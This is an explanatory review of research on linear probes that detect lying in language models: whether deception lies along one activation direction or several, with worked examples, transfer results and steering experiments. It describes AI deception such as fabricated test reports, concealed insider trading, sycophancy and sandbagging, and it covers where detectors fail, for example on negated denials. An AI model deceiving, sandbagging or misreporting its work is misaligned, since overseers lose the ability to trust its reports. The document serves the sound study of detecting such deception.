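# Whether language models represent deception along one direction or several

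## What a deception direction is, and what "one" or "several" could mean

Large language models sometimes produce statements that they internally represent as false. Since the early 2020s, researchers have tried to detect such lies from a model's internal states, the numbers it computes while it writes, and simple classifiers trained on these numbers often do well. Many of these classifiers find a single direction in the space of internal states along which lies score high and honest answers score low. Researchers disagree about what that direction is. A model might have one direction for all deception or a separate one for each kind, and some directions found so far may track something that merely accompanies lying, such as playing a role.

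### From activations to a score

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes how the model then passes these lists through a series of computations called layers. Each layer first moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, then transforms each token's list separately. The model uses the final list at the last token to compute the probability of every possible next token.

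An activation is the list of numbers a model computes for a given token at a given layer. In Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta that many of the studies use, an activation has 8,192 numbers, so it can be treated as a point in 8,192-dimensional space. A direction is a vector in that space, and projecting an activation onto it gives a single number, called a score. A linear probe learns one direction from labelled examples and classifies new activations by their scores, without receiving the text itself.

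Suppose activations had two numbers instead of thousands. Three honest answers sit at (1, 1), (2, 3) and (3, 2), and three lies at (4, 2), (5, 4) and (6, 3). The simplest way to get a direction is to subtract the average honest answer from the average lie:

θ = μ(lie) − μ(honest) = (5, 3) − (2, 2) = (3, 1)

The score of a new activation x is θ·x, here three times its first number plus its second. A strict projection also divides by the length of θ, which doesn't change the order of the scores. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) uses this difference of means on true and false statements. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) applies it to deception and counts an answer as deceptive if its score is above a threshold.

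The other common method, logistic regression, looks for the weights w and the constant b in

p(lie) = σ(w·x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

that give the correct labels the highest probability. When a straight line can separate the training data perfectly and nothing restrains the size of the weights, w ends up pointing across the widest gap between the two groups. In the example that gap runs from (3, 2) to (4, 2), so w points along (1, 0). The two methods have learned different directions from the same six answers. Four new answers show the consequence:

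| New answer | Activation | Score along (3, 1) | Score along (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie A | (4, 3) | 15 | 4 |
| Lie B | (3, 1) | 10 | 3 |
| Honest C | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| Honest D | (2, 5) | 11 | 2 |

The usual measure of success, AUROC, is the chance that a random lie scores above a random honest answer. There are four pairs to compare. Along (3, 1), the lie scores higher in three of them, because lie B falls below honest answer D, so the AUROC is 0.75. Along (1, 0), the lie scores higher in all four, so the AUROC is 1. Guessing gives 0.5. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) notes that at 0 the ranking is completely inverted. The probe has then picked up a real difference but scores honest answers above lies.

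Honest answer D scores so high because of its second number, which happened to be slightly larger among the training lies. If that number measured how theatrical the wording was, the difference of means would have reflected theatricality as well as lying. A feature like this, which accompanies deception in some data but isn't deception itself, is called a proxy. Logistic regression can also go wrong, and Marks and Tegmark describe a case in which a second feature partly overlaps with the truth direction. Logistic regression then tilts away from the truth direction, which reduces the interference, while the difference of means stays on it.

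Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions align. It is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, so 1 means identical, 0 perpendicular and −1 opposite. The probes (3, 1) and (1, 0) have a cosine similarity of 3/√10, or about 0.95, even though their AUROCs differ by a quarter. Low values can also mislead. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that their activations varied appreciably along fewer than 100 of the 8,192 dimensions, so two probes can look dissimilar because of dimensions that hardly affect any score. A more direct test is transfer, which measures how well a probe trained on one kind of data ranks examples of another kind.

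### What the labels stand for

The example used the labels "lie" and "honest" without defining them. Researchers have applied such labels to at least four different things, and they often treat a probe for one as a probe for another.

The simplest property a direction could represent is whether a statement is true. Marks and Tegmark trained probes on sentences such as "The city of Chicago is in Canada", which are true or false no matter who says them.

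What a model believes can differ from what is true. A model with out-of-date training data can state a falsehood in good faith, and a model can lie by stating something true that it believes is false. In *Telling FIBS* (2026), Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues attribute a belief to a model if the conversation so far contains clear evidence for it, if the model asserts it once the pressure to say otherwise is gone, or if the model's training could not have succeeded without it. They compare two models that deny having the same hidden goal. The denial is a lie from the model trained to have the goal and honest from the one that was not. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty under pressure, asks a model related questions to elicit its beliefs, and counts the answers as a belief only if they agree.

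A disagreement between a probe and a model's output does not establish that the model is lying. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) studied cases in two older models where a probe picked the right answer and the model's output did not. In most of these cases, the probe or the model had low confidence.

Intent to deceive is harder to identify. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone else in order to bring about some outcome. An actor speaks falsehoods without this aim. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden has misled its owner, but it may only have learned that whining opens doors. A person can also intend to deceive with a true statement. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach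 to LLM Deception*, cites an American court case in which an examiner asked a Mr. Bronston whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He replied that his company had once had one, which was true but suggested that he had never had one himself, although he had.

Many probes instead learn from an instruction to be dishonest. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) describe the standard recipe in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. The researcher tells the model to pretend to be either an honest person or a deceptive one, and in both cases starts the model's reply with the same opening of a factual sentence ("The blue whale is the..."). The probe learns to tell which instruction the model received. The researcher discards the last five tokens of the reply so that the probe cannot use the truth of the completed fact. Natarajan and colleagues interpret the resulting direction as one of deceptive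 intent. Smith and colleagues give a reason to doubt this, since a model that plays a liar on request may be following an instruction without trying to deceive anyone.

Von Klinski and colleagues compared eight earlier probes for truth, lying or deception, which differed most in their training data. Some were trained on true and false statements about cities, others on instruction pairs or on stories whose characters had a motive to deceive, and one on only the answers "yes" and "no" to the question of whether the model is a helpful AI. If two such probes point in different directions, the model may represent two kinds of deception differently, or the probes may have been trained to detect different things.

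### Kinds of deception

Four kinds recur in the experiments:

- Fabrication is asserting something the model represents as false. A coding assistant that never ran the tests reports that they all passed.
- Concealment is leaving out what the listener would want to know. A trading assistant explains a purchase by market conditions and does not mention the inside tip behind it.
- Sycophantic agreement is endorsing a user's false claim although the model gives the right answer when asked neutrally. A model picks answer B to a mathematics question, then switches to A for a user who claims a doctorate and prefers A.
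- Sandbagging is deliberately performing below one's ability, or denying an ability one has. A model that can answer a dangerous biology question tells the user that it does not know.

The boundaries between these four kinds are loose. A false "I don't know" is both sandbagging and a lie, whereas the trading assistant may never say anything untrue. Deception can also be divided more finely. Natarajan and colleagues worked from an older taxonomy with sixteen kinds, including bluff, forgery, white lie and partial truth. Any kind can be instructed, when the prompt asks for it, or spontaneous, when an incentive or pressure leads to it without a request. The number of directions a study reports will depend partly on how finely it divides the kinds.

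### Three claims in one sentence

"Deception is one direction" can mean that lies of every kind score higher than honest answers along some direction. It can also mean that training on any one kind of lie finds this direction, in which case it should transfer well between every pair of kinds. Or it can mean that the model relies on the direction when it deceives, so that pushing its activations along the direction would change whether it lies.

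A probe trained on one kind of deception can miss a direction that separates several kinds from honesty. In a two-dimensional example, honest answers lie close to (0, 0), fabrications close to (1, 3) and concealments close to (1, −3). A difference-of-means probe trained on fabrications learns the direction (1, 3). It gives concealments a score of about 1 − 9 = −8, below the honest answers' 0, so its AUROC on concealment is near 0. A probe trained on concealments has a cosine similarity of −0.8 with it. These results don't show that the two kinds have nothing in common, because the direction (1, 0) separates both from honesty. Pooled training, which fits one probe to several kinds at once, finds that direction.

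The existence of a single direction that separates both kinds of deception from honesty is also a weaker condition than it sounds. If the fabrications had been near (1, 0) and the concealments near (0, 1), the direction (1, 1) would have separated both from honesty, even though the model represented them along perpendicular lines. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for many such directions.

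Liu and colleagues caution that a successful probe does not show that the model uses the feature the probe detects. Smith and colleagues likewise acknowledge that a feature which is active whenever a model lies could be a cause of the lie or a byproduct of it. Stress in human liars is comparable, since an interrogator can exploit it but people can lie without it. Use by the model is one of Herrmann and Levinstein's four conditions for calling an internal representation a belief, along with accuracy, coherence and uniformity across topics.

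The experimental results on use are mixed. *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (2026) applies the four conditions to large models and reports that steering activations along probe directions reliably changes what the models do. Ying and colleagues, working with Llama models, found that some of the three claims can hold without the others. Probes trained on ordinary kinds of truth did little better than chance on sycophantic lies, while a single probe trained on all the data did well throughout. But steering a model along the general direction slightly weakened its preference for correct answers.

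"Several directions" is also ambiguous. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) repeatedly trained a probe on the activations and removed its direction before training the next. They found from 20 to nearly 100 directions that encode deception, depending on the model. This is evidence of many directions for the same deceptive arguments, but it doesn't show whether fabrication and sandbagging have different ones.

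### The main views, and why the answer matters

Some researchers hold that a general direction exists. Marks and Tegmark argued that sufficiently large models represent the truth of factual statements along one direction, and later work refined this to a plane spanned by two directions. Natarajan and colleagues think deception is too varied for one probe and recommend separate probes for separate kinds. Ying and colleagues propose that general, narrow and partly shared directions coexist in the same model. A more sceptical view is that many probes have learned proxies. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) found that early truth probes failed to generalise in very basic ways, and von Klinski and colleagues trace many failures of later probes to features such as compliance with instructions.

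The disagreement matters most to anyone who wants to detect a kind of lie that is absent from the training data. This is normal in safety work because, as Smith and colleagues argue, nobody yet has a set of examples they can confidently label as strategic deception. If training on any one kind of lie recovers a general direction, instructed lies about cities and whales would be enough, and these are easy to produce. If each kind has its own direction, a developer has to guess in advance which kinds to prepare for. If the answer is a mixture of the two, broad training data would be the better choice, but the next kind of lie might not resemble any of it. If the probes detect proxies for deception, more data containing the same proxies will not help.

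In tests so far, lie detectors have done much worse on unfamiliar kinds of lies. Goyal, Cen and Ho (*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, 2026) trained probes, which were small neural networks rather than linear probes, on instructed lies from four open models. With the most data and the fullest access to the models' internals, the average AUROC was 0.99 on new examples of the same kind and 0.67 on kinds absent from the training data. Cooney (*Did you lie?*, 2026) tested detectors on prompted lies from 31 open models and on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs. Every activation-based detector performed much worse on the trained models.

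Hollinsworth and colleagues have since obtained strong results in Cooney's setting with probes trained on about 153,000 varied transcripts. Their most expressive probe is a small transformer, the type of network language models use, and it combines information from many layers and tokens. Its success is encouraging for detection, but it doesn't show whether the information about deception lies along one direction, along several, or in a more complicated structure.

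## The case for one general direction

Supporters of a single direction argue that a language model predicts text better if it tracks whether the text so far is reliable, because a writer who gets one fact wrong is more likely to get the next one wrong too. If the model represents this along one direction, then in every lie, whatever its topic or wording, the model asserts something that its own activations place on the false side of that direction. When transfer fails, supporters say the training data may have contained an easier cue than truth, or the model may have been too small to form a general notion of truth, so they expect transfer to improve with more varied data and larger models.

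Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, showed how such a direction could form in a one-layer transformer. They trained it on data that grouped true statements with other true statements and false ones with other false ones. The model memorised individual facts within a few steps. Much later it learned to separate true from false linearly, which improved its predictions of the following text. Experiments with ordinary pretrained models supported this pattern. This is a plausible explanation of how a truth direction arises, but a toy model can't show that a large one relies on the same direction when it deceives someone.

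### True and false statements

Marks and Tegmark used statements about facts so simple that a model has almost certainly learned them. Each dataset followed one template: a city is in a country, a Spanish word means an English word, or one number between fifty-one and ninety-nine is larger (or smaller) than another. They first looked for where Llama 2 models store whether a statement is true. They gave a model two labelled examples, then the statement that Chicago is in Canada to label TRUE or FALSE. They replaced one activation at a time with its counterpart from an otherwise identical prompt about Toronto, and measured how far the model's answer moved towards TRUE. Some of the activations that had an effect encoded the city's name or the final answer. The others were at the statement's last word and full stop, where a model could store whether the whole statement is true.

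They then plotted these activations along the two directions in which the activations varied most. In the models with 13 and 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), true and false statements formed separate clusters, even though the plotting method did not use the labels. In the 7-billion model, number comparisons clustered by surface features instead, such as whether they contained the word "eighty". In the 13-billion model, true statements separated from false ones along opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" comparisons, but in the 70-billion model they separated along a common direction. The one-direction view predicts this trend with size.

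A direction like this could track only how probable a sentence is, since true sentences are often more probable. To check, Marks and Tegmark trained a probe on text that makes no factual claims and ends in either a likely or an unlikely word. The probe did well on the translation statements, where truth and probability correlate at 0.95, but did worse than chance on datasets where true statements tend to be less probable than false ones.

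Wording is another possible cue. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained classifiers only on the short sequences of words and letters in each statement, without a language model. The table compares their accuracy with that of the original difference-of-means probes. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5.

| Training data | Test data | Wording alone | Probe, Llama 2 13B | Probe, Llama 2 70B |
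|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Cities and negated cities | Negated translations | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Negated cities | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| "Larger than" | "Smaller than" | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

Transfer from number comparisons to Spanish vocabulary is strong evidence for a general direction, because the two share almost no words and a classifier that uses only wording does no better than chance. Scores within a single dataset are weaker evidence, since Garg found that wording alone gave 97 to 99% accuracy within the two number datasets.

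The failed transfer from "larger than" to "smaller than" looks damaging, but it is compatible with a general truth direction. Marks and Tegmark suggest that a second feature can agree with truth in one dataset and disagree with it in another. Suppose the activation for a number comparison is

x = t·u + b·v

where t is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, b is +1 if the first number is the bigger one and −1 if it is the smaller one, and u and v are perpendicular directions. In "larger than" statements b always equals t, so the difference of means is 2(u + v). In "smaller than" statements b equals −t, and the score of a statement along u + v is

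(u + v)·x = t(|u|² − |v|²)

If v is longer than u, meaning that the model represents relative size more strongly than truth, the probe ranks every false statement above every true one. That would fit the accuracy of 0.07 in the 13-billion model. In the 70-billion model, u and v would have to be about equally long. Pooled training removes the second feature, as in the earlier example of fabrication and concealment, and the pooled probe is the one that transferred to Spanish vocabulary. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that negated statements cause a similar inversion in a model's early layers but not in its middle ones.

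Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, found further signs that the direction comes from the model and not from the probe. Probes for truth had an AUROC of 1 on Llama 3.1 8B with its trained weights, but only 0.50 to 0.58 when the weights were random. Probes trained only on simple statements also transferred to trivia and multiple-choice exam questions, and they generally did better on the exam questions than probes trained on questions from the same exam. More capable models also had more consistent truth directions. Probes trained on affirmative statements failed on the negated versions in all six topics for Llama 2 7B and succeeded in all six for Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. However, Bao and colleagues counted any AUROC above 0.5 as success, which is a low bar.

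### One probe from forty datasets

If transfer fails because of cues specific to one dataset, training on more varied data should fix it. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*. A hyperplane is the flat boundary perpendicular to a direction, so a universal hyperplane would mean a universal direction.

They first trained a probe on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. It was 82% accurate on new questions from the same set but averaged 54% across eight other datasets, where guessing gives 50%. They then assembled 49 datasets covering 17 tasks, trained a probe on 41 of them, and tested it on the other eight, which belonged to three tasks absent from training: answering short questions, summarising and completing sentences. Average accuracy rose to about 70%, compared with 65% when they asked the model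 whether each answer was correct.

Accuracy generally rose with the number of training tasks, whereas ten examples per dataset worked about as well as 800. One would expect this if each new dataset helps to cancel cues that the others contain. The pooled method reached 77% accuracy in another model, Mistral 7B.

An accuracy of 70% still leaves many errors, and some may reflect gaps in the model's knowledge, since the labels record what is correct and not what the model believes. The single direction found by the probe may also not correspond to a single feature in the model. Liu and colleagues selected the most informative attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) from across the model and joined their outputs into one long list, rather than using the activation at a single layer. A single boundary in that combined space could draw on different heads for different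 tasks.

### From false statements to dishonest answers

All of these experiments concern truth. Marks and Tegmark explicitly excluded deception from their definition, along with wrong answers that a user has asked for. To extend their case to deception, one has to show that a direction found in simple data also separates honest from dishonest behaviour.

In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) introduced the contrast between honest and dishonest instructions that many later studies have adapted. At each token of a true statement, they subtracted the activation under one instruction from the activation under the other. They called the direction along which these differences varied most the honesty direction. It distinguished the two instructions in more than 90% of new examples.

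They then tested the direction on prompts that gave the model an incentive to lie but no instruction to do so. In one, a student has thrown out the teacher's gradebook and has to report a grade of D−. The model at first gives the true grade. When the user adds that the student needs to avoid a bad grade, the model claims a B+, and the dishonesty score rises. The score also rose at phrases where the model only considered what a lie would achieve, and it flagged hallucinations, which are errors but not necessarily lies. These few illustrative scenarios show that transfer can happen, but not how often.

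Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) measured this kind of transfer in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*. They trained linear probes on Llama 3.3 70B with two datasets, one built from contrasting instructions, following Zou and colleagues, and the other from replies to simple role-playing scenarios. They then tested the probes in more realistic settings, including concealed insider trading and sandbagging on a safety evaluation. The test AUROCs were between 0.96 and 0.999. At a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chats unrelated to deception, the probe caught 95 to 99% of the deceptive responses.

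This is the most direct evidence for a general deception direction in a large model. Insider trading and sandbagging have little in common with reciting a fact under instruction, so a probe that had picked up only the style of its training prompts should not have done so well. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues still considered the performance insufficient for a robust defence against deception. A false-positive rate of 1% would mean 10,000 false alarms in a million harmless chats. The rate could be higher in practice, because ordinary chats are an easy comparison, and an honest reply from a trading assistant under pressure may score higher than an honest reply in an ordinary chat.

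The boldest claims of generality come from studies of small models. In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) tested whether a deception probe trained on one language or model works on another. For the language test, Nyoma trained a probe on English lies about capital cities told by Qwen2.5 1.5B. The probe separated lies from honest answers perfectly in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German (AUROC of 1). The result was the same when Nyoma padded the honest prompts to the length of the lying ones.

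Testing a probe on a different model takes an extra step, because the models' activations have different lengths and their dimensions don't correspond. Nyoma gave three models from different families the same 48 neutral prompts, then represented each activation as a list of 48 numbers, its cosine similarities to that model's activations for those prompts. These lists can be compared across models. Probes trained on one family and tested on another had an average AUROC of 0.933. The average was 0.821 when the method of eliciting lies also changed, from a role-play to a bluffing game.

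The experiments behind these numbers are narrow. The three models have between 1.5 and 3.8 billion parameters, and the test across families used 24 facts. Within each format, all the lie prompts shared a template. The role-play prompts announced a fiction game while the honest prompts were short, direct questions, so a probe could score perfectly by detecting the game. The bluffing test only partly addresses this, since it also tells the model to make someone believe something false. Changing the format also reduced transfer more than changing the model did. Within a single family, transfer between the two formats averaged 0.873. When Nyoma matched prompt lengths across families, transfer between Qwen and SmolLM2 was still 0.87 to 0.90, but transfer from Qwen to Phi-3 fell from 0.96 to nearly 0. The cause of this drop is unclear because padding affected Phi-3's activations unusually strongly.

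### Dishonesty from fine-tuning

Researchers can also create dishonest behaviour by training a model on wrong answers. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) fine-tuned two versions of each of five models, one on correct answers to TruthfulQA questions and the other on plausible wrong ones. Linear probes distinguished the two versions' activations with AUROCs of at least 0.9997. The probes transferred to exam questions, with AUROCs above 0.99 for four models and 0.91 for the smallest, Pythia 1.4B.

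Zolfaghari then measured the effective rank of the activations, which is roughly the number of dimensions over which they spread. The lowest value was about 1.06 in both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, so nearly all the variation lay along one direction. The lowest value in Pythia was 2.6, and in the two Gemma 2 models the effective rank never fell below 60. If this measure reflects how models represent dishonesty, then only some model families represent it along one dominant direction.

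The effective rank may not be a good measure of how many directions represent dishonesty, because it covers all the variation in the activations, including variation in topic and length. A value near 1 therefore doesn't establish that the dominant direction is the one separating the two versions. A high value in Gemma also doesn't mean that dishonesty is spread over many dimensions, since a linear probe, which needs only one direction, still separated the Gemma versions perfectly.

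A more basic problem with treating this as evidence about lying is that the two sets of activations come from different models, and fine-tuning leaves a trace whatever its content. When Zolfaghari fine-tuned pairs of models on data unrelated to honesty, probes also told these apart, with AUROCs of 0.99 to 1. This trace pointed in a largely different direction from the honesty probe, but the honesty direction scored only 0.52 to 0.59 on reworded versions of TruthfulQA-style questions, which a direction for dishonesty in general should have handled easily. The fine-tuned models also may not have retained the right answers, in which case their wrong answers weren't lies. The study is best understood as evidence that training on falsehoods leaves a simple linear trace, and it adds little to the case for a general lie direction.

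### Separation, transfer and use

The experiments support the claim that one direction separates lies from honest answers, at least for the kinds of lie they cover. A single probe detected both concealed insider trading and sandbagging in Llama 3.3 70B. The pooled probe of Ying and colleagues and the detectors trained on the varied FIBS transcripts also support the claim, although the best of those detectors was not linear. Other kinds of deception may not lie along the same direction.

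However, training a probe on just one kind of lie does not reliably find that direction. A probe trained only on TruthfulQA was nearly useless elsewhere, and one trained on "larger than" statements was wrong about almost every "smaller than" statement in a 13-billion-parameter model. Zolfaghari notes that probes trained on paired honesty instructions have also transferred well to some deception settings but fallen close to chance in others. Transfer can also work better in one direction than the other. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026), probes trained on spontaneous deception were nearly perfect on instructed deception, while probes trained on instructed deception did less well on spontaneous deception.

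A weaker claim still holds, which is that some training sets isolate what lies have in common much better than others. The good ones either vary everything except honesty or hold everything else fixed. In three of the four models in *The Geometry of Lies* (2026), a direction built from such contrasts transferred better than probes trained on a single dataset. This is useful to developers because careful design of the training set can partly replace examples of every kind of lie.

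The evidence that models rely on the direction is much better for judging statements than for lying. Marks and Tegmark added their truth direction to the activations of false statements and recorded D, the probability that the model answers TRUE minus the probability that it answers FALSE. They expressed the effect as

(D after the shift − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements)

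A value of 0 means that the shift did nothing, and 1 means that the model treated false statements exactly like true ones. In Llama 2 13B, adding the difference of means from city statements and their negations to false statements scored 0.85, and subtracting it from true statements scored 0.97 for the reverse effect. The tests used statements about Spanish vocabulary, so the effect carried over to a new topic. Logistic regression on the same data scored only 0.33 and 0.52, although the two methods classified the Spanish statements about equally well. A probe can therefore be accurate without finding the direction that most affects the model's output.

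One control result complicates this evidence, because the direction for probable text had an effect of 0.70 on false statements even though it was a poor guide to truth. The reason may be that truth and probability nearly coincide on these vocabulary statements, but Marks and Tegmark list the result among the questions they could not answer.

The results on lying itself conflict. Zou and colleagues made a model lie about the world's highest mountain by subtracting their honesty direction. When they added the direction to a model that had been told to lie, it answered truthfully. Adding it also raised Llama 2 13B's accuracy on TruthfulQA from 36% to 42%. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) found that steering towards honesty moved a lying model's activations closer to those of truthful answers, though not straight towards them.

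Nyoma got no such effect in Qwen2.5 1.5B. Adding the deception direction made the outputs incoherent, such as "Harmony" where the answer was Mercury. The outputs for all eight test questions had at first seemed to be wrong answers, but none was a plausible lie. Subtracting the direction from a lying model never restored truthful answers. Similarly, in Zolfaghari's experiments, steering strong enough to change the answers often reduced the text to repetition.

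A model may use a direction even if steering along it fails, because the researcher may have intervened in the wrong layers. *Interpretability of LLM Deception* reports that activations pass through three stages when a model lies, and finds the same stages in 20 models from four families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Steering reduced lying only when applied to the layers of the third stage.

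## Why truth may need two dimensions: affirmative and negated statements

A probe that detects truth should still work when a sentence contains the word "not", but Levinstein and Herrmann found that early truth probes failed on such sentences. Using an existing method, they trained small neural networks to classify statements as true or false from the activations of LLaMA 30B, an older model from Meta. They tested each probe on a topic absent from its training data. On scientific facts, accuracy was 81 to 83%, depending on the layer.

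They then negated some of the test statements, so "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", which is false. Accuracy fell to between 37 and 41% on negated facts, and to between 43 and 56% on negated statements about companies. Guessing would give about 50%, and the probes did worse than that in five of the six tests. Adding the affirmative versions of the test statements and negated statements from the other topic to the training data raised accuracy to only 53 to 63%.

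Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned a feature that accompanies truth in the training sentences but not more generally. The experiment with extra training data is weak evidence for this, because a probe could classify nearly all of that data correctly while ignoring negation. For the test on negated facts, the training data contained about 16,000 affirmative statements and 550 negated ones. The scores below 50% are more informative. A probe that had learned nothing relevant should score about 50%, so a score of 37% suggests that it learned a feature that is related to truth but changes sign when a sentence is negated.

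### Two directions for truth

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failure with a formula for the activation at the end of a statement:

a = μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

Here μ is the average activation for the statement's topic, τ is +1 if the statement is true and −1 if it is false, and p is the statement's polarity, +1 for affirmative and −1 for negated. The general truth direction, t_G, is the one along which true statements score higher than false ones whatever their polarity. Along the polarity-sensitive truth direction, t_P, true statements score higher than false ones when both are affirmative and lower when both are negated.

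The product τ·p is +1 if the statement would be true with any "not" removed, and −1 if it would be false. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" both get +1, because Paris is in France. A model could therefore represent t_P by encoding whether the names match, before taking the negation into account.

For affirmative statements p is +1, so the formula becomes a = μ + τ(t_G + t_P). A probe trained only on these learns the direction t_A = t_G + t_P. For negated statements it becomes a = μ + τ(t_G − t_P), and the corresponding direction is t_N = t_G − t_P. If we apply the affirmative probe to a negated statement and leave out the topic average, the score is

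t_A·(τ·t_N) = τ(|t_G|² − |t_P|²)

This expression matches the one for "larger than" and "smaller than" comparisons, with polarity in place of relative size. A probe trained on affirmative statements therefore reverses its labels on negated statements if t_P is longer than t_G.

Suppose t_G = (1, 0) and t_P = (0, 1.5), so that they are perpendicular and have lengths 1 and 1.5. Then t_A = (1, 1.5) and t_N = (1, −1.5). Their dot product is 1 − 2.25 = −1.25 and each has a squared length of 3.25, so their cosine similarity is −1.25/3.25, or about −0.38. With the topic average set to zero, four statements about Paris get these scores:

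| Statement | τ | p | Activation | Score along t_A | Score along t_G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | (1, 1.5) | 3.25 | 1 |
| Paris is in Germany | −1 | +1 | (−1, −1.5) | −3.25 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Germany | +1 | −1 | (1, −1.5) | −1.25 | 1 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | (−1, 1.5) | 1.25 | −1 |

Along t_A, the true affirmative statement scores higher than the false one, but the true negated statement scores lower than the false one. Both true statements score 1 along t_G, and both false ones score −1.

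This matters for lie detection because many lies are denials. A trading assistant that has used an inside tip might write "I did not use inside information". In the example, this false negated statement would score 1.25 along t_A, on the same side as true affirmative statements, while an innocent assistant's truthful denial would score −1.25. A detector trained only on affirmative sentences could therefore classify the lie as true and the truthful denial as false.

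### Fitting and testing the classifier

Bürger and colleagues used this formula to build a lie detector called TTPD (Training of Truth and Polarity Direction). Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, later tested it on other data and set out how to fit it:

1. Subtract the topic average μ from each training activation.
2. Find the t_G and t_P that best fit the formula by least squares. If the four kinds of statement are equally common, t_G is simply the average of τ(a − μ).
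3. Use logistic regression to find a separate direction q that distinguishes affirmative from negated statements, whether or not they are true.
4. Compute two scores for each activation, t_G·a and q·a, and train another logistic regression to predict truth from them.

The final classifier doesn't use t_P, but including t_P in the least-squares fit keeps t_G from drifting towards t_A when the training data contain more affirmative than negated statements, as Levinstein and Herrmann's data did. The score along q lets the classifier use different thresholds along t_G for affirmative and negated statements, which helps if negation also shifts activations in ways unrelated to truth.

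The training data were simple labelled statements on a few topics, including Marks and Tegmark's sets on cities and Spanish vocabulary. Bürger and colleagues report 94% accuracy on factual statements and about the same on more realistic lies. For the realistic test, they used 52 scenarios from earlier research in which a model receives context and then writes its own reply. The first author sorted Llama 3 8B Instruct's replies into lies and honest answers by hand, according to the paper's code repository, sciai-lab's *Truth is Universal*.

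An online summary of *Truth is Universal* compares TTPD with two other methods on these scenarios. In that version of the experiment, TTPD reached 95%, ordinary logistic regression 79%, and a method that learns without truth labels 73%. TTPD's advantage over logistic regression suggests that modelling polarity helped it generalise from sentences about cities to a model's own lies, which is a substantial change.

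However, 52 scenarios is a small test. The conference abstract by Bürger and colleagues reports an accuracy of only 82% on realistic lies for a detector based on the general truth direction, so the result may depend on details of the method. In *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025) found that truth directions transferred well between short conversations that end on a lie, but poorly to longer formats.

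In the title of their paper, Bürger and colleagues use "universal" to mean that the same two-dimensional structure appears in several language models, including Llama 3 8B, Llama 2 13B and Gemma 7B. Each model still needs its own fitted directions. The word does not imply the much stronger claim that one direction covers every kind of lie.

### When the second dimension appears

If t_P exists only because of negation, it should make no difference in data without negated statements. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, tested this on Qwen2.5 1.5B with pairs of affirmative sentences that differ in one word, such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". Vicidomini subtracted one sentence's activation from the other's, which removes most of what the sentences share, and then took the direction that accounts for most of these differences across all the pairs.

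Adding the next most important direction to this single direction barely changed the classifier's AUROC. On 45 pairs about common facts, it was 0.938 with one direction and 0.931 with two. On 250 pairs from CounterFact, a larger set of more obscure facts, it was 0.792 with one and 0.795 with two.

The result changed when Vicidomini wrote each fact as a true and a false statement, each in affirmative and negated form. A direction fitted to affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on new affirmative statements and 0.079 on negated ones. The general direction scored 0.954 on the negated statements. The cosine similarity between the affirmative and negated directions was −0.415, close to the −0.38 in the worked example. If t_G and t_P were perpendicular in this model, t_P would be about 1.56 times as long as t_G.

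Vicidomini also mixed affirmative and negated pairs without labelling their polarity. The direction that accounted for most of the differences had a cosine similarity of 0.959 with t_P and only 0.157 with t_G. Methods that look for truth or honesty by taking the direction of greatest variation, as Zou and colleagues did with paired honesty instructions, may therefore find a direction whose relation to truth changes from one part of a varied dataset to another.

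The study supports the account of Bürger and colleagues, but it ran the four-way test on only one small model. Vicidomini also argues that truth takes up more dimensions when a model doesn't know the facts or when the facts are very mixed, because a full logistic probe outperforms the single direction by 0.051 on the common facts and by 0.203 on a mixture of two datasets. That conclusion doesn't follow, since a logistic probe also classifies by projecting onto one direction. The gap shows that the direction of greatest difference is not the one that best separates true from false, and leaves open whether a second dimension is needed.

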